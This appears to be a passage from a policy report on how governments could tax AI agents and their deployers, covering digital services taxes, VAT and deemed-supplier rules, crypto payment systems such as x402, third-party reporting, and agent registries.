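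The plan could not work without the United States. The treaty needed at least 30 countries holding 600 of 999 votes, and the United States had 486 votes because so many of the affected companies are American. US ratification would have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Countries missed their June 2024 deadline for signing the treaty, and President Trump rejected the whole deal in January 2025.

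In April 2026, leading members of the OECD's wider tax group wanted to return to the subject but had no timeline, according to EY's *OECD releases 'Secretary-General Tax Report'* (2026). In May, the G7 countries set a modest goal for the end of the year, which Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026) quotes as a "shared understanding of challenges posed to the international tax system". Britain has promised to drop its tax once an international solution is in place, so it will probably keep the tax for years unless American pressure forces a change.

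### Pressure from the United States

Most of the companies that pay these taxes are American. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for large technology companies, calls the taxes discriminatory (Wham 2026, *CCIA Releases Report on Cost, Status of Key Digital Services Taxes*). The thresholds apply to companies from any country, but legislators knew which companies exceeded them.

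Canada gave up its digital services tax under this pressure. The 3 percent tax applied retroactively from 2022, and the first payments were due on June 30, 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over it on June 27, and two days later Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. Canada's parliamentary budget office had expected it to raise about C$7 billion over five years.

From 2020, India had a broader tax, which charged foreign companies 2 percent of their online sales to Indians, including sales of their own services. It could have applied to a translation agent with Indian sales above 20 million rupees, a little over $200,000. India ended this tax in August 2024 and ended an older 6 percent levy on online advertising in April 2025, while trying to reach a trade deal with the United States.

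Other countries have resisted American pressure. Tax Notes International reported in a May 2026 headline that Poland's tax would proceed despite the American reaction. Britain kept its tax after Trump threatened in April to "impose a big tariff" (quoted in Lacey, 2026, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*). France has also kept its 3 percent tax. In June, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine and champagne (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, from the Chinese news outlet Yicai).

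On June 26 Trump extended the threat to all goods from any country that imposed a DST on American companies. The threat would be harder to carry out than a year earlier. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. That leaves Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires an investigation. The US government has used Section 301 against DSTs before. In January 2021 it found the British tax discriminatory, but it never collected the tariffs it had prepared. In July 2026 Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU, but over fines on technology companies rather than DSTs.

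The threat is still serious, because Britain sells roughly £60 billion of goods a year to the United States, while its DST raises less than £1 billion. A British tax aimed at American AI companies would carry the same risk.

The EU evidently thinks the risk has fallen. In November 2026 António Costa, the president of the European Council, proposed a 3 percent DST to help pay for the EU's next budget. AFP's *EU targets Big Tech with new tax to fund budget* (2026) reports that it would apply to companies with digital revenue of at least €50 million in the EU and worldwide revenue above €750 million. *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the tax is expected to raise €5 billion a year and that Germany seems to have stopped resisting it. One of the European Parliament's budget negotiators told Politico that American trade threats had become less likely since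 Trump's party did badly in the midterm elections.

The Commission's president says the proposed digital tax has "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026), but Sweden is skeptical of new taxes and the plan needs every member's consent. Governments would not return to the details until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026).

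### Sales as a presence

Some countries have instead changed their definition of a taxable presence. Under a "significant economic presence" rule, a foreign company with enough sales or users in a country can owe tax on its profit, even if it has no office there. India's rule, in force since 2021, applies to companies with more than 20 million rupees of Indian sales or at least 300,000 Indian users.

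Tax treaties override India's rule, so it has little effect on a company resident in Ireland, which has a treaty with India. Bermuda has no full tax treaty with India, so if the translation agent's Bermuda company sold $300,000 of translations to Indians, India could claim tax on the profit, which would be about $180,000 at the agent's usual margin. The rule is therefore more useful against a company in a tax haven than against most multinationals.

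India would still have to work out the profit of a company whose accounts are abroad. Kenya avoids this by assuming that profit is 10 percent of sales and taxing it at 30 percent, which amounts to 3 percent of sales. In 2025 it also abolished the exemption for small sellers. If a tenth of the translation agent's customers were Kenyan, it would owe Kenya $3,000 on sales of $100,000 there, even if it made a loss.

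### Taking the tax out of the payment

A customer's country can also require the customer to withhold tax. In 2021 the United Nations added Article 12B to its model tax treaty, which gives developing countries more taxing rights than the OECD's model does. The article lets a country tax payments to foreign companies for "automated digital services", which it defines as online services "requiring minimal human involvement from the service provider". The drafters had search engines and cloud computing in mind, but the definition also closely fits the services an AI agent provides.

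The two countries agree on the rate, and the UN's guidance suggests 3 or 4 percent. At 3 percent, a Kenyan company that bought $1,000 of translations would send $970 to the agent and $30 to the Kenyan government. There is no minimum size. A seller can instead choose to pay ordinary tax on 30 percent of its estimated profit in the country. With $100,000 of sales and a 60 percent margin, the translation agent would be taxed on $18,000. At a rate of 25 percent, it would owe $4,500, more than the $3,000 it would lose to withholding. If its margin fell to 20 percent, the ordinary tax would be only $1,500.

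Withholding works when the customer is a business that files accounts. A private person who pays for one translation by card is unlikely to deduct 3 percent and send it to the government. Few treaties include Article 12B so far.

The table assumes that the translation agent has a tenth of its sales, or $100,000, in each place.

| Tax | Does it cover the agent's service? | Tax due |
| --- | --- | --- |
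| UK digital services tax | No | $0 |
| Proposed EU digital services tax | No | $0 |
| India's former 2 percent levy | Yes, but sales are below the minimum | $0 |
| India's economic presence rule | Yes, but sales are below the minimum | $0 |
| Kenya's economic presence tax | Yes | $3,000 |
| Withholding under Article 12B at 3 percent | Yes | $3,000, if all customers are businesses |

### The talks at the United Nations

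The UN tax convention could spread such rules much further. Negotiators have three years and nine sessions to finish it, according to Bajpai, and are due to deliver the final text in late 2027. If its protocol on cross-border services let customers' countries tax digital services from companies with no permanent establishment there, it would do what Amount A was supposed to do, possibly for much smaller companies too.

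The United States walked out of the talks on a UN tax convention in February 2025. Its existing treaties would still protect American AI companies from new taxes on their profits, whatever the other countries agreed. Some governments want the convention to require members to renegotiate conflicting treaties, as Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports, but a member cannot renegotiate a treaty with a country that refuses.

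## VAT and sales tax on what agents sell and buy

Value added tax (VAT) depends mainly on what the customer pays and where the customer lives, while taxes on profit depend on facts about the seller, such as where its managers are. Most countries outside the United States could apply VAT to the translation agent's sales today.

### How VAT works

Every business in a chain of sales adds VAT to its prices, subtracts the VAT it paid its suppliers and sends the difference to the government. *AI agents as Intermediaries* (Briselius, 2025), a master's thesis at Lund University, describes businesses as collecting the tax for the state, while the final consumer is supposed to bear it.

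Suppose the translation agent's company, its cloud company and all its customers are in one country with a 20 percent VAT. The customers are private individuals, and the cloud company makes no taxable purchases.

| | Sales before VAT | VAT charged | VAT deducted | VAT sent to the government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud company | $400,000 | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Translation company | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 |
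| Total | | | | $200,000 |

If computing costs doubled, the total would stay the same, but the cloud company would send $160,000 of it and the translation company $40,000.

These figures assume customers will pay $1,200,000 including VAT. If competition kept the total at $1,000,000, the VAT would be about $167,000 and the translation company's profit would fall from $600,000 to about $433,000.

If the customers are businesses, they pay the same $200,000 of VAT but deduct it from the VAT on their own sales, so the government keeps nothing from the translations themselves. A furniture maker might pay $1,000 plus $200 of VAT for a translated manual. It gets the $200 back, but it charges VAT on the full price of its tables, which has to cover the cost of the manual. The government therefore taxes the manual when somebody buys a table, and without the deduction it would tax the manual twice.

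When the seller is abroad, the business customer usually works out the VAT itself, under a procedure called the reverse charge. In an example from Bloomberg Government's *Why Location Matters for Borderless Workers and Value-Added Tax*, an Italian company sends an employee to a French affiliate and invoices it without VAT, and the affiliate accounts for the tax in France. Most businesses declare and deduct the tax on the same return, so they pay nothing. Banks and hospitals usually can't deduct all of it, because much of what they sell is exempt from VAT. If a bank bought $1,000 of translations from an agent in Bermuda, it could owe up to $200 in VAT, and the tax authority could easily find the bank to collect it.

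### A tax that follows the customer

In the version of the example where a Bermuda company uses computers in Finland and sells to private customers in ten countries, Finland would normally charge no VAT on the computing because the buyer is a foreign business. The company would therefore have no VAT to deduct and would owe the full $200,000, or $20,000 to each of the ten countries. By comparison, Kenya's economic presence tax would raise $3,000 from the same sales.

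Canada probably couldn't tax the agent's profit, and it has given up its digital services tax. But it has applied its version of VAT to foreign digital sellers since 2021. At the federal rate of 5 percent, it would collect $5,000 on sales of $100,000, and some provinces would add their own tax.

This works because countries have changed their rules to tax online services where the customer lives. The OECD recommends taxing them there, requiring foreign sellers to register through a simplified system, and using online platforms to help collect the tax. The OECD's *Overview and Implementation Status of Internationally Recommended Solutions for Digital Trade* (2026) counts 116 jurisdictions that have reformed VAT to cover digital services.

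Automation can even let a country collect VAT that it couldn't collect before. The Tax Adviser's *VAT challenges in AI product development* describes a hypothetical American company, TutorCo, that sells live language lessons by video. Foreign VAT doesn't apply because tax authorities treat the lessons as personal services supplied from the United States. TutorCo then adds a chatbot for automated conversation practice. Many countries would class the chatbot as a digital service because it needs so little human involvement, so TutorCo may owe British VAT when a student in Britain subscribes.

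Replacing a human translator with an agent could have the same effect, so the customer's country may gain a claim to VAT. By contrast, Canada lost its claim to tax profit when an agent replaced the saleswoman in Toronto. A seller might try to avoid the VAT claim by paying someone to glance at each translation and then describing the service as human translation.

EU law defines a taxable person as anyone who independently carries out "any economic activity, whatever the purpose or results of that activity", according to a page from the EU's Court of Justice. A seller can owe VAT without making a profit or having a European office, but it must be a person. Briselius concludes that the taxable person is the company that operates the agent, not the agent.

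Briselius also argues that somebody always deployed the program and can be held responsible for it. If a court found that nobody was responsible for an ownerless agent, the agent's sales might fall outside VAT, because the EU taxes only what a taxable person supplies. The state would lose little on sales to businesses, since most would have deducted the tax anyway, but it would lose the full $200,000 on sales to consumers.

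Even so, VAT depends less on who the seller is than any other major tax does. That is one argument for relying on it more, but *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that consumption taxes may fail under full automation. VAT also does not tax profit that nobody spends on consumption.

### Companies with no people

Applying VAT to a company that AI agents operate without staff still requires determining where the company is established. According to the VAT news site VATupdate, a 2026 Bloomberg Tax analysis found that EU rules can apply to these "zero-person companies", but only if a human such as a director or founder is identified, because that person's location helps show where the company is established.

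HMRC's *VAT Place of Supply of Services*, another part of the British tax authority's manual, follows an EU ruling that a business is established where it makes the essential decisions about its general management and carries out its central administration. If an agent does both on rented computers, that place could be almost anywhere. If a founder in London set the agent's goals, the tax authority would have better reason to treat the business as established in London than at the data center.

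When a company sells digital services to consumers, this matters less for VAT than for the tax on profit, because the customer's country gets the VAT either way. It still affects which authority supervises the company and whether the company qualifies for the exemptions given to small domestic businesses.

Britain, for example, doesn't require a business established there to register for VAT until its taxable sales exceed £90,000 in 12 months. A business with no British establishment has no such threshold. PKF Littlejohn's *What is ‘business establishment’ for VAT purposes?* says that a company needs more than a registered office to be established in Britain. It also needs something like British-resident staff or directors, an office that they use, or in-person board meetings in Britain. A London-registered company run by an agent, with its one director in Bermuda, would have none of these,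 so it would probably have to register as soon as it sold a translation to a British consumer.

However, the rules aren't entirely consistent. HMRC notes several cases in which tribunals treated a registered office as an establishment for receiving services, even though the company did no business there. Such a company might therefore count as established in Britain when it buys computing but not when it sells translations.

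A company can also have a "fixed establishment" in a second country. The EU's court set the standard in 1985 in *Berkholz*, a case about gaming machines on ferries between Germany and Denmark. The people and the equipment needed to provide the service must both be permanently present. In 2021 the court found that a Jersey company that owned and let a building in Vienna had no fixed establishment there, because it had no staff of its own in Austria.

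Under these rulings, servers and agents alone are unlikely to be a fixed establishment, as the analysis summarized by VATupdate also finds. A server that a company runs in Finland could therefore be a permanent establishment for profit tax but not a fixed establishment for VAT. *Human-Free Structure Fixed Establishment under EU VAT* argues that a "dynamic and pragmatic" reading of the current definition could cover businesses without people, but concedes that this reading might contradict *Berkholz*.

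When the customers are businesses, little money depends on whether an agent's servers count as a fixed establishment. Kancelaria Skarbiec's *Fixed Establishment for VAT Purposes* explains that a fixed establishment determines whether the seller or the customer has to account for the tax. If the servers don't count, the customer normally accounts for it under the reverse charge.

### Sellers that never register

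Registration thresholds spare small businesses paperwork but leave some sales untaxed. Ghana recently raised its threshold from 200,000 to 750,000 cedis, according to BDO's *Indirect Tax News*. An agent could exploit a threshold by copying itself, just as it could multiply a personal tax allowance. If 40 British companies each ran a copy of the translation agent and sold $25,000 of translations, each would be well below the £90,000 threshold, provided it counted as established in Britain. HMRC can treat an artificially divided business as a single one, but it would first have to discover that the 40 companies were connected.

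Foreign agents that ignore the rules are harder to tax. A private customer doesn't file a VAT return and probably won't notice that the tax is missing. The Bermuda company could charge $1,000,000 for translations that cost $1,200,000 from a competitor that charges VAT, or match the competitor's price and keep the extra $200,000.

Honest sellers can also misidentify a customer's country, which they infer from evidence such as the billing address, internet address and payment details. If a Canadian's shopping agent runs in Finland, its internet address may point to Finland while the payment card points to Canada. VATupdate's *Agentic Commerce and EU VAT Compliance* (2025) warns that AI buyers make the customer's location harder to verify and create opportunities for evasion.

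### Making the platform pay

Governments already partly solve the problem of missing sellers with deemed-supplier rules, which treat a platform as if it had bought the product from the merchant and resold it to the customer. The platform must then collect the VAT. *The Intermediary Collection Model in the European VAT System* traces the spread of these rules in the EU from electronic services to goods and then to parts of the sharing economy.

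For digital services, the EU's court looks mainly at the platform's power over the sale. In a 2023 case about OnlyFans, a subscription site, it considered whether the platform authorized payment or delivery, or set the general terms. Any one of these powers can make the platform the deemed supplier, even if customers know who the real seller is. The court confirmed this approach on October 9, 2025, in a case about Xyrality, a German game developer that sold in-app purchases through an app store in Ireland. Kuldkepp discusses the case in *ECJ clarifies VAT Treatment of online platforms in XYRALITY GmbH*.

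If the translation agent sold through such a store, the store would owe the VAT, even if no one could identify the agent's owner. A $10 translation with 20 percent VAT would cost the customer $12, and the store would send $2 to the government. To escape the tax, the agent would have to sell directly and give up the store's customers.

The rule for goods is narrower. In the EU it covers imports worth up to €150 and sales to consumers by merchants established outside the EU. Britain's version also leaves out most sales by British merchants, so some foreign merchants pretend to be British. *Extending deemed reseller rules to combat VAT fraud*, published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports an estimate that these merchants make up to £3.2 billion of sales a year. Amazon, which commissioned the estimate, has proposed making marketplaces collect VAT for every merchant, and puts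 the gain at up to £700 million a year. If agents made it cheaper to run dozens of companies with British addresses, the case for Amazon's proposal would be stronger.

### When the agent does the shopping

Agents are also becoming buyers. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that 10 million Americans downloaded the app for Meta's Muse agent in 40 days. Shopping was its most common use, and purchases averaged more than $200.

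When an agent shops for someone, the sale is legally between the merchant and the human customer, but the company operating the agent may have to collect the tax. Aleksandra Bal of the payments company Stripe argues this in Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Goes Shopping, Creates Tax Challenges* (2026). She thinks an app that confirms an order and processes the payment is likely to meet the EU's deemed-supplier test.

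Suppose a customer in Paris tells a shopping agent to find a lamp, and it orders one from a Chinese merchant for €100 before tax. French VAT is €20. If the agent's operator is the deemed supplier, it must collect that tax. If it failed to do so, it would owe the €20 itself, while a 4 percent commission on the sale would earn it only €4.

Briselius is less certain than Bal. The thesis finds that operators of current shopping agents for goods lack the powers that mattered in the OnlyFans case, because the merchant sets the price, receives the payment and ships the goods. But a separate EU rule for goods requires only that the platform "facilitates" the sale, which means bringing the customer and merchant into contact so that a sale takes place through its interface. An agent with its own checkout meets this definition.

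The operator could still avoid liability, but only if it set none of the terms of sale and took no part in ordering, delivery, or authorizing the payment. The European Commission's guidance counts providing a checkout as taking part in ordering, but the guidance isn't binding. Briselius therefore considers liability the stronger view but calls the result contested.

The thesis covers only purchases that the customer confirms. If an agent chose the lamp, ordered it and paid without asking, its operator would probably find it harder to deny involvement. But an operator that only sends customers to the merchant's website is generally not liable, so a company can avoid the tax duty by moving the checkout there.

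### American sales tax

Most American states charge sales tax only once, when the final customer buys. A shop can normally buy goods for resale tax-free, but many other business purchases are taxable, so the tax can build up along the supply chain.

In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Supreme Court let states require sellers with no physical presence there to collect sales tax. States then passed marketplace-facilitator laws, which put that duty on platforms. According to Bal, every state with a sales tax has such a law. The laws usually apply to a platform that lists merchants' products and handles customers' payments, directly or through another company, so a shopping agent with a checkout would often be covered. Unlike the EU's rule for goods, these laws also apply to sales by domestic merchants.

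A seller or platform typically has to collect the tax in a state once it reaches about $100,000 of annual sales there, or in some states 200 transactions. If a tenth of the translation agent's sales were to Americans, spread evenly over the 50 states, it would sell $2,000 of translations in each and owe nothing in most of them. A large marketplace would pass the threshold, so the agent's sales could become taxable if it sold through one.

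But many states don't tax the service. They designed their sales taxes for physical goods and extended them to services unevenly. California generally taxes neither services nor software delivered online, while Hawaii, New Mexico and South Dakota tax most services. An automated translation might count as a service, software or data processing, depending on the state. The facilitator laws don't close this gap, because a marketplace has no tax to collect if the product isn't taxable.

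### AI at the OECD's VAT forum

More than 300 representatives from 104 jurisdictions, businesses and other organizations discussed VAT at an OECD forum in Paris in January 2026. In its statement on the meeting, the OECD (2026) listed the implications of AI among the "emerging challenges" for VAT, alongside crypto-assets, but didn't propose any rules for AI agents.

According to the OECD's agenda (2026), the session on AI was about using it to design tax policy, detect errors and fraud, and help businesses comply. None of the listed topics involved agents as sellers or buyers. In June, an OECD official said that AI had cut the time some tax authorities spend tracking unpaid VAT from nine months to three (Bloomberg Government, *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says*, 2026).

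## How tax authorities would find the income and collect the tax

The London deployer may owe British tax on her Bermuda company's profit, but HMRC will collect it only if she declares the income or somebody else reports it. Experience with ordinary taxpayers suggests that HMRC shouldn't count on her to declare it.

### What people do when nobody else reports their income

The best evidence comes from Denmark. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyzes an experiment on more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

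Because the authority chose people at random, the audits measured evasion among ordinary taxpayers, not just suspicious ones. The working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* put the evasion rate at 0.3 percent for income that employers, banks and others had already reported, and 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reported. The second figure is probably too low, since an audit can miss income that leaves no trace. The threatening letters made people declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on income that others reported, because people were already declaring almost all of it.

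American figures follow the same pattern. The table uses the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024).

| Type of income | What the IRS gets | Share misreported | Tax underreported, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wages | Reports and withheld tax | 1% | $9 billion |
| Pensions, interest, dividends and similar | Reports | 6% | $22 billion |
| Profits of sole proprietors and farms, rents and similar | Little or nothing | 55% | $179 billion |

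The percentages, still the latest available, come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016. The IRS should have updated its estimates in the fall of 2025 but has delayed them, according to *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* by Johnson, who used to run the agency's data office. The estimates also don't fully cover cryptocurrency, because the IRS lacks the data.

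Some of the gap between 6 and 55 percent may be due to the people rather than the reporting, since someone who dislikes paying tax can choose to be self-employed. But this is very unlikely to explain all of it.

Suppose an American ran the translation agent in her own name and misreported her income at the average rate. She would hide $36,000 of the $600,000 profit if a third party reported it, and $330,000 if no third party did. At the illustrative rate of 20 percent, the state would lose $7,200 in the first case and $66,000 in the second, although she owed the same tax in both.

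Third parties usually report a business's revenue but not its costs, so the business can still overstate its costs. When Ecuador's tax authority told companies that it knew about revenue they had not declared, they admitted to it but raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. The deployer could likewise declare all $1,000,000 of sales and invent computing bills. The tax authority would therefore want reports from both the cloud company and the company that processed the sales.

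### Payments through banks and cards

Andon Labs' 15 online businesses had US bank accounts and took card payments, so their money moved through companies with reporting duties. A company that processes cards for an American merchant generally has to report the merchant's total card payments to the IRS each year. Marketplaces and payment apps have to report only sellers who receive more than $20,000 from more than 200 sales in a year.

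EU countries require online platforms to report what many of their sellers earn. Since 2024, European banks and payment companies have also had to report anyone who receives more than 25 cross-border payments in a quarter, a rule meant to catch VAT fraud. If Europeans paid the Bermuda company by card, it would soon pass that limit and appear in the data even if it never registered for VAT.

The data would identify the company but not necessarily the woman in London. More than 100 jurisdictions exchange information about bank accounts, but the rules generally require a bank to identify a company's foreign owners for this purpose only if the company earns its income mainly from investments. A company that sells translations counts as an active business, so its Bermuda bank wouldn't have to report the British owner. HMRC might not hear of the company until she paid herself.

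### How agents pay each other

Cards are a poor fit for purchases that cost a fraction of a cent, and a bank wants to know who its customer is. *A402* (2026), a paper that proposes a payment system for agents, points out that agents may have no legal identity to show a bank, but they don't need one to use a crypto wallet. The best-known system for paying from such wallets is x402. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that websites had hardly used. A payment has five steps:

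1. The agent requests something from a website, such as a page of market data.
2. The website replies with a price.
3. The agent signs an authorization to pay, usually in USDC, a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value, in this case one dollar).
4. A company called a facilitator checks the authorization, sends the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The website delivers the data.

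The buyer needs no account, subscription or card, according to documentation from Fireblocks, a company that stores and moves digital assets. Agents can also sell. Base is a blockchain that carries many of these payments, and its guide *Accepting Payments* shows a user telling an agent to sell market data for $0.01 a request.

The main check happens at the facilitator. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs a large one, which has handled more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million, according to Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator*. Coinbase says it declines payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk wallets. The check covers the wallet's history and doesn't require the owner's name or tax number. A government could ask facilitators to also refuse wallets with unpaid tax. But any compliant facilitator can settle an x402 payment, according to Fireblocks, so a blocked agent could try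 another one.

The card networks are stricter. Mastercard requires agents to register and pass verification before they can make payments on their users' behalf. In June 2026 it announced a second service, for rapid small payments between agents (Mastercard (2026)). The Paypers' *Mastercard launches Agent Pay for Machines for AI commerce* reports that these payments can settle through cards, bank accounts or stablecoins. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* describes the card and crypto systems as starting to converge. Convergence would help tax authorities if the card networks' identity checks spread to stablecoins, but it would make their work harder if stablecoin payments drew agents away from those checks.

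*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) compares x402 with three other new standards. Google's AP2 verifies that a user authorized an agent's purchase. ACP, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, connects AI assistants to merchants. MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, handles payments between machines. None of these functions shows a tax authority who ultimately profits from a sale.

### How much money moves this way

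Very little income is escaping through x402 so far. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 280 days of x402 payments on Base, up to June 2026. They counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. At least 54 percent of the value was fictitious, with wallets paying themselves or sending money around a closed loop. The researchers could trace only about $188,000 to a named service, so independent trade was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million.

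Hodge, who works for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, examined three blockchains and tried to separate agents from ordinary scripts. After removing suspicious payments, $25.6 million remained, of which between 0.6 and 7.5 percent seemed to come from agents. The upper estimate is about $1.9 million in more than a year, and a 20 percent tax on that amount, ignoring costs, would raise about $384,000. This estimate may be too low, because Hodge's test excludes agents that repeatedly pay the same price for the same service.

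The studies also show how much a tax authority can learn from a public ledger. It can see every payment, which is more than it can see in most bank accounts. Like Ling and colleagues, it can also look for wallets that got their first money from the same source, then trace that money to an exchange that has a customer's name on record. But a shared source doesn't prove a shared owner, because some wallet companies fund many customers' agents from a single account. And an inspector who treated every incoming payment as income would tax millions of dollars that had only moved between wallets and returned to where they started.

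### New reporting rules for crypto

Governments have begun requiring crypto businesses to report on their customers, much as banks do. The OECD's Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) calls for countries to collect this information and send it to the customer's home country. The EU applies the framework through a law called DAC8, and the United States has its own Form 1099-DA.

| Rules | First year covered | First results |
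| --- | --- | --- |
| CARF | 2026 in the first group of countries | Exchanges between countries in 2027 |
| DAC8 | 2026 | Exchanges between EU countries by September 30, 2027 |
| Form 1099-DA | 2025 for sale proceeds, 2026 for many purchase prices | Forms sent in early 2026 |

Nearly 50 jurisdictions planned to start exchanging data under CARF in 2027. A second group, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, planned to follow in 2028, and the United States in 2029. Until then, an American exchange has no duty under CARF to report a British customer.

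These rules will make it harder to turn crypto into ordinary money unnoticed. If the London deployer moved the agent's USDC to her own account at a British exchange and sold it there, HMRC would learn her name and the amount. But CARF has the same gap as the rules for banks. If the Bermuda company sold the USDC instead, the exchange wouldn't have to report the company's foreign owners if it counted as an active business. Form 1099-DA generally doesn't cover corporations or foreign customers. Where it does apply, it records the sale of a digital asset, so the IRS wouldn't learn from it that the money had come from selling translations.

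The Treasury tried to extend the American rules to decentralized exchanges, which let people trade directly from their own wallets through programs on a blockchain. A regulation it issued in December 2024 would have required the businesses that run the websites for such trading to report users' sales from 2027. The industry objected that these businesses never hold customers' money and often don't know who the customers are. Congress overturned the regulation, and President Trump signed the repeal in April 2025. The repeal also bars the Treasury from issuing a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorizes it.

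The objection reasonably describes how decentralized exchanges work now. But that arrangement also lets an agent trade one cryptocurrency for another without anyone having to report the trade. If the agent also pays its suppliers in crypto, it may never need to use an exchange that requires a name.

### Collecting from an agent with no owner

An ownerless agent still depends on other businesses, each of which knows something about the agent and can withhold money or a service from it.

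The computing provider knows how much computing the agent uses and how it pays. It could add a tax to the bill, as an earlier section described, or shut the agent down, which is a strong threat because the agent can't earn while it is off. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, to keep hackers from renting servers anonymously. A tax authority could use the same records. But an agent that buys computing piece by piece through a system like x402 might give the provider only a wallet address.

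A model company such as Anthropic or OpenAI may know more about the agent's business than the cloud company does, because the agent's documents and instructions pass through its model. It could tell that the agent was translating contracts for paying customers, though not necessarily what they paid, and it could suspend the agent's access to the model. Enforcing tax this way would require the company to read customers' work for the government, which many businesses would refuse to allow. The agent could also switch to a freely downloadable model.

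Stablecoin issuers are easy to find. Hodge found that 99.6 percent of the value of x402 payments was in USDC, a stablecoin issued by the American company Circle. Circle can freeze the USDC in any wallet, and a 2025 American law that takes effect by January 2027 will require issuers to be able to freeze tokens under a lawful order. Circle can see a wallet's balance on the public ledger, but it knows the owner's name only if the owner deals with Circle directly. So the tax authority would first have to show that the wallet belonged to a business that owed tax.

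The issuer could in principle also take a percentage of every transfer, but it can't distinguish a sale from someone moving money between their own wallets. Ling and colleagues found that 85 percent of x402 payments on Base were fictitious or stayed within a group of linked wallets. A tax on all x402 payments would therefore fall mostly on transfers that produced no income. Agents could also switch to a cryptocurrency that no company can freeze, although they could then no longer buy from sellers who accept only USDC.

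Crypto exchanges know their customers' names and sales, and they can already deduct tax. India has required a 1 percent deduction from most crypto sales since July 2022. If an agent sold $1,000,000 of crypto it had earned, this deduction would raise $10,000 without anyone calculating the agent's profit. However, much Indian trading moved to foreign exchanges after the deduction began, and the deduction would raise nothing from an agent that never sold its crypto.

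Customers know what they bought and how much they paid. Under existing American law, a business that pays a contractor $2,000 or more in a year must generally withhold 24 percent if the contractor provides no taxpayer number. If every customer did this to the translation agent, they would withhold $240,000 a year, nearly twice the $126,000 that a corporation would owe on the same profit. A deployer who was only pretending not to own the agent would then have a good reason to come forward, file a return and claim the difference. If the agent really had no owner, the state would keep the money.

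A private person buying one translation won't withhold tax, so the state would need the card company or platform to do it, much as platforms already collect VAT for their sellers. The American rule also generally doesn't apply to work a foreign company does abroad, so a seller could try to avoid withholding by claiming to be in Bermuda. A legislature could close that gap by requiring withholding on payments to any seller that doesn't verify its identity, wherever it claims to be.

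To avoid all these businesses, even an agent that runs a downloadable model in an uncooperative country would have to sell only to private customers, accept only crypto, and never convert it. It would then give up most of its potential customers.

Relying on intermediaries could put the whole burden on financial institutions. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records a concern, raised at a June 2026 meeting on agent payments, that regulators can reach only these institutions and that the technology companies behind the payment systems would stay unregulated. If banks and card companies had to withhold tax and x402 facilitators didn't, the rule would push agents toward x402.

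### Registering agents

A more direct solution is to require every agent to be registered under an owner's name. Participants at the same meeting proposed registries of verified agents, mainly to keep out fraudsters, and some expected merchants to decide which agents could trade.

A voluntary register of AI agents, ERC-8004, already exists, and anyone can add an agent to it on several blockchains. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found more than 170,000 registrations by mid-May 2026, less than four months after the register opened. Most were placeholders. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid file and a working service. Each registration is a token that its holder can transfer, so an agent may get a new owner without anyone checking who that owner is.

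The register also lets users rate agents, but a buyer or an inspector probably could not rely on those ratings to recognize a real business. Faking or ruining an agent's reputation typically cost less than six cents, and 59 to 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, showed signs of belonging to a coordinated group of false identities.

A tax register of agents would have to be compulsory and check each owner's identity. It would work best if an unregistered agent couldn't get paid, which is roughly how Mastercard treats agents that want to make payments. Even then, a deployer could pay a stranger to be the registered owner, as people do with companies. Enforcement would also be awkward because, as Hodge points out, a payment by an agent looks the same on a blockchain as a payment by a simple script. It would be easier to require every business wallet to be registered, whoever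 or whatever operates it.

*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious register. Every agent or robot above a certain size would have an "activity passport" recording its legal owner, location, underlying model, type of work, output, and energy and computing use. The taxpayer would still be the company that benefits from the agent's work.

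A second ledger would estimate how much AI, robots, people, data and other capital each contributed to a company's output. In the paper's example, a delivery company adds $1,000,000 of value in a month with 30 human couriers, 40 AI dispatch agents and 50 delivery robots. The ledger credits 25 percent to the AI and 30 percent to the robots, so $550,000 counts as automated before costs are deducted.

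Those percentages are hard to defend. If the company persuaded an auditor that the AI had contributed 15 percent, the automated total would fall by $100,000 a month. The paper acknowledges that the estimates would be noisy. It also predicts that companies would split up tasks or claim that AI had only assisted workers it had replaced, attackers would feed the system false data, and operators would route transactions through tax havens. An agent could also copy itself to keep each copy below the size limit, as it could with a VAT threshold.

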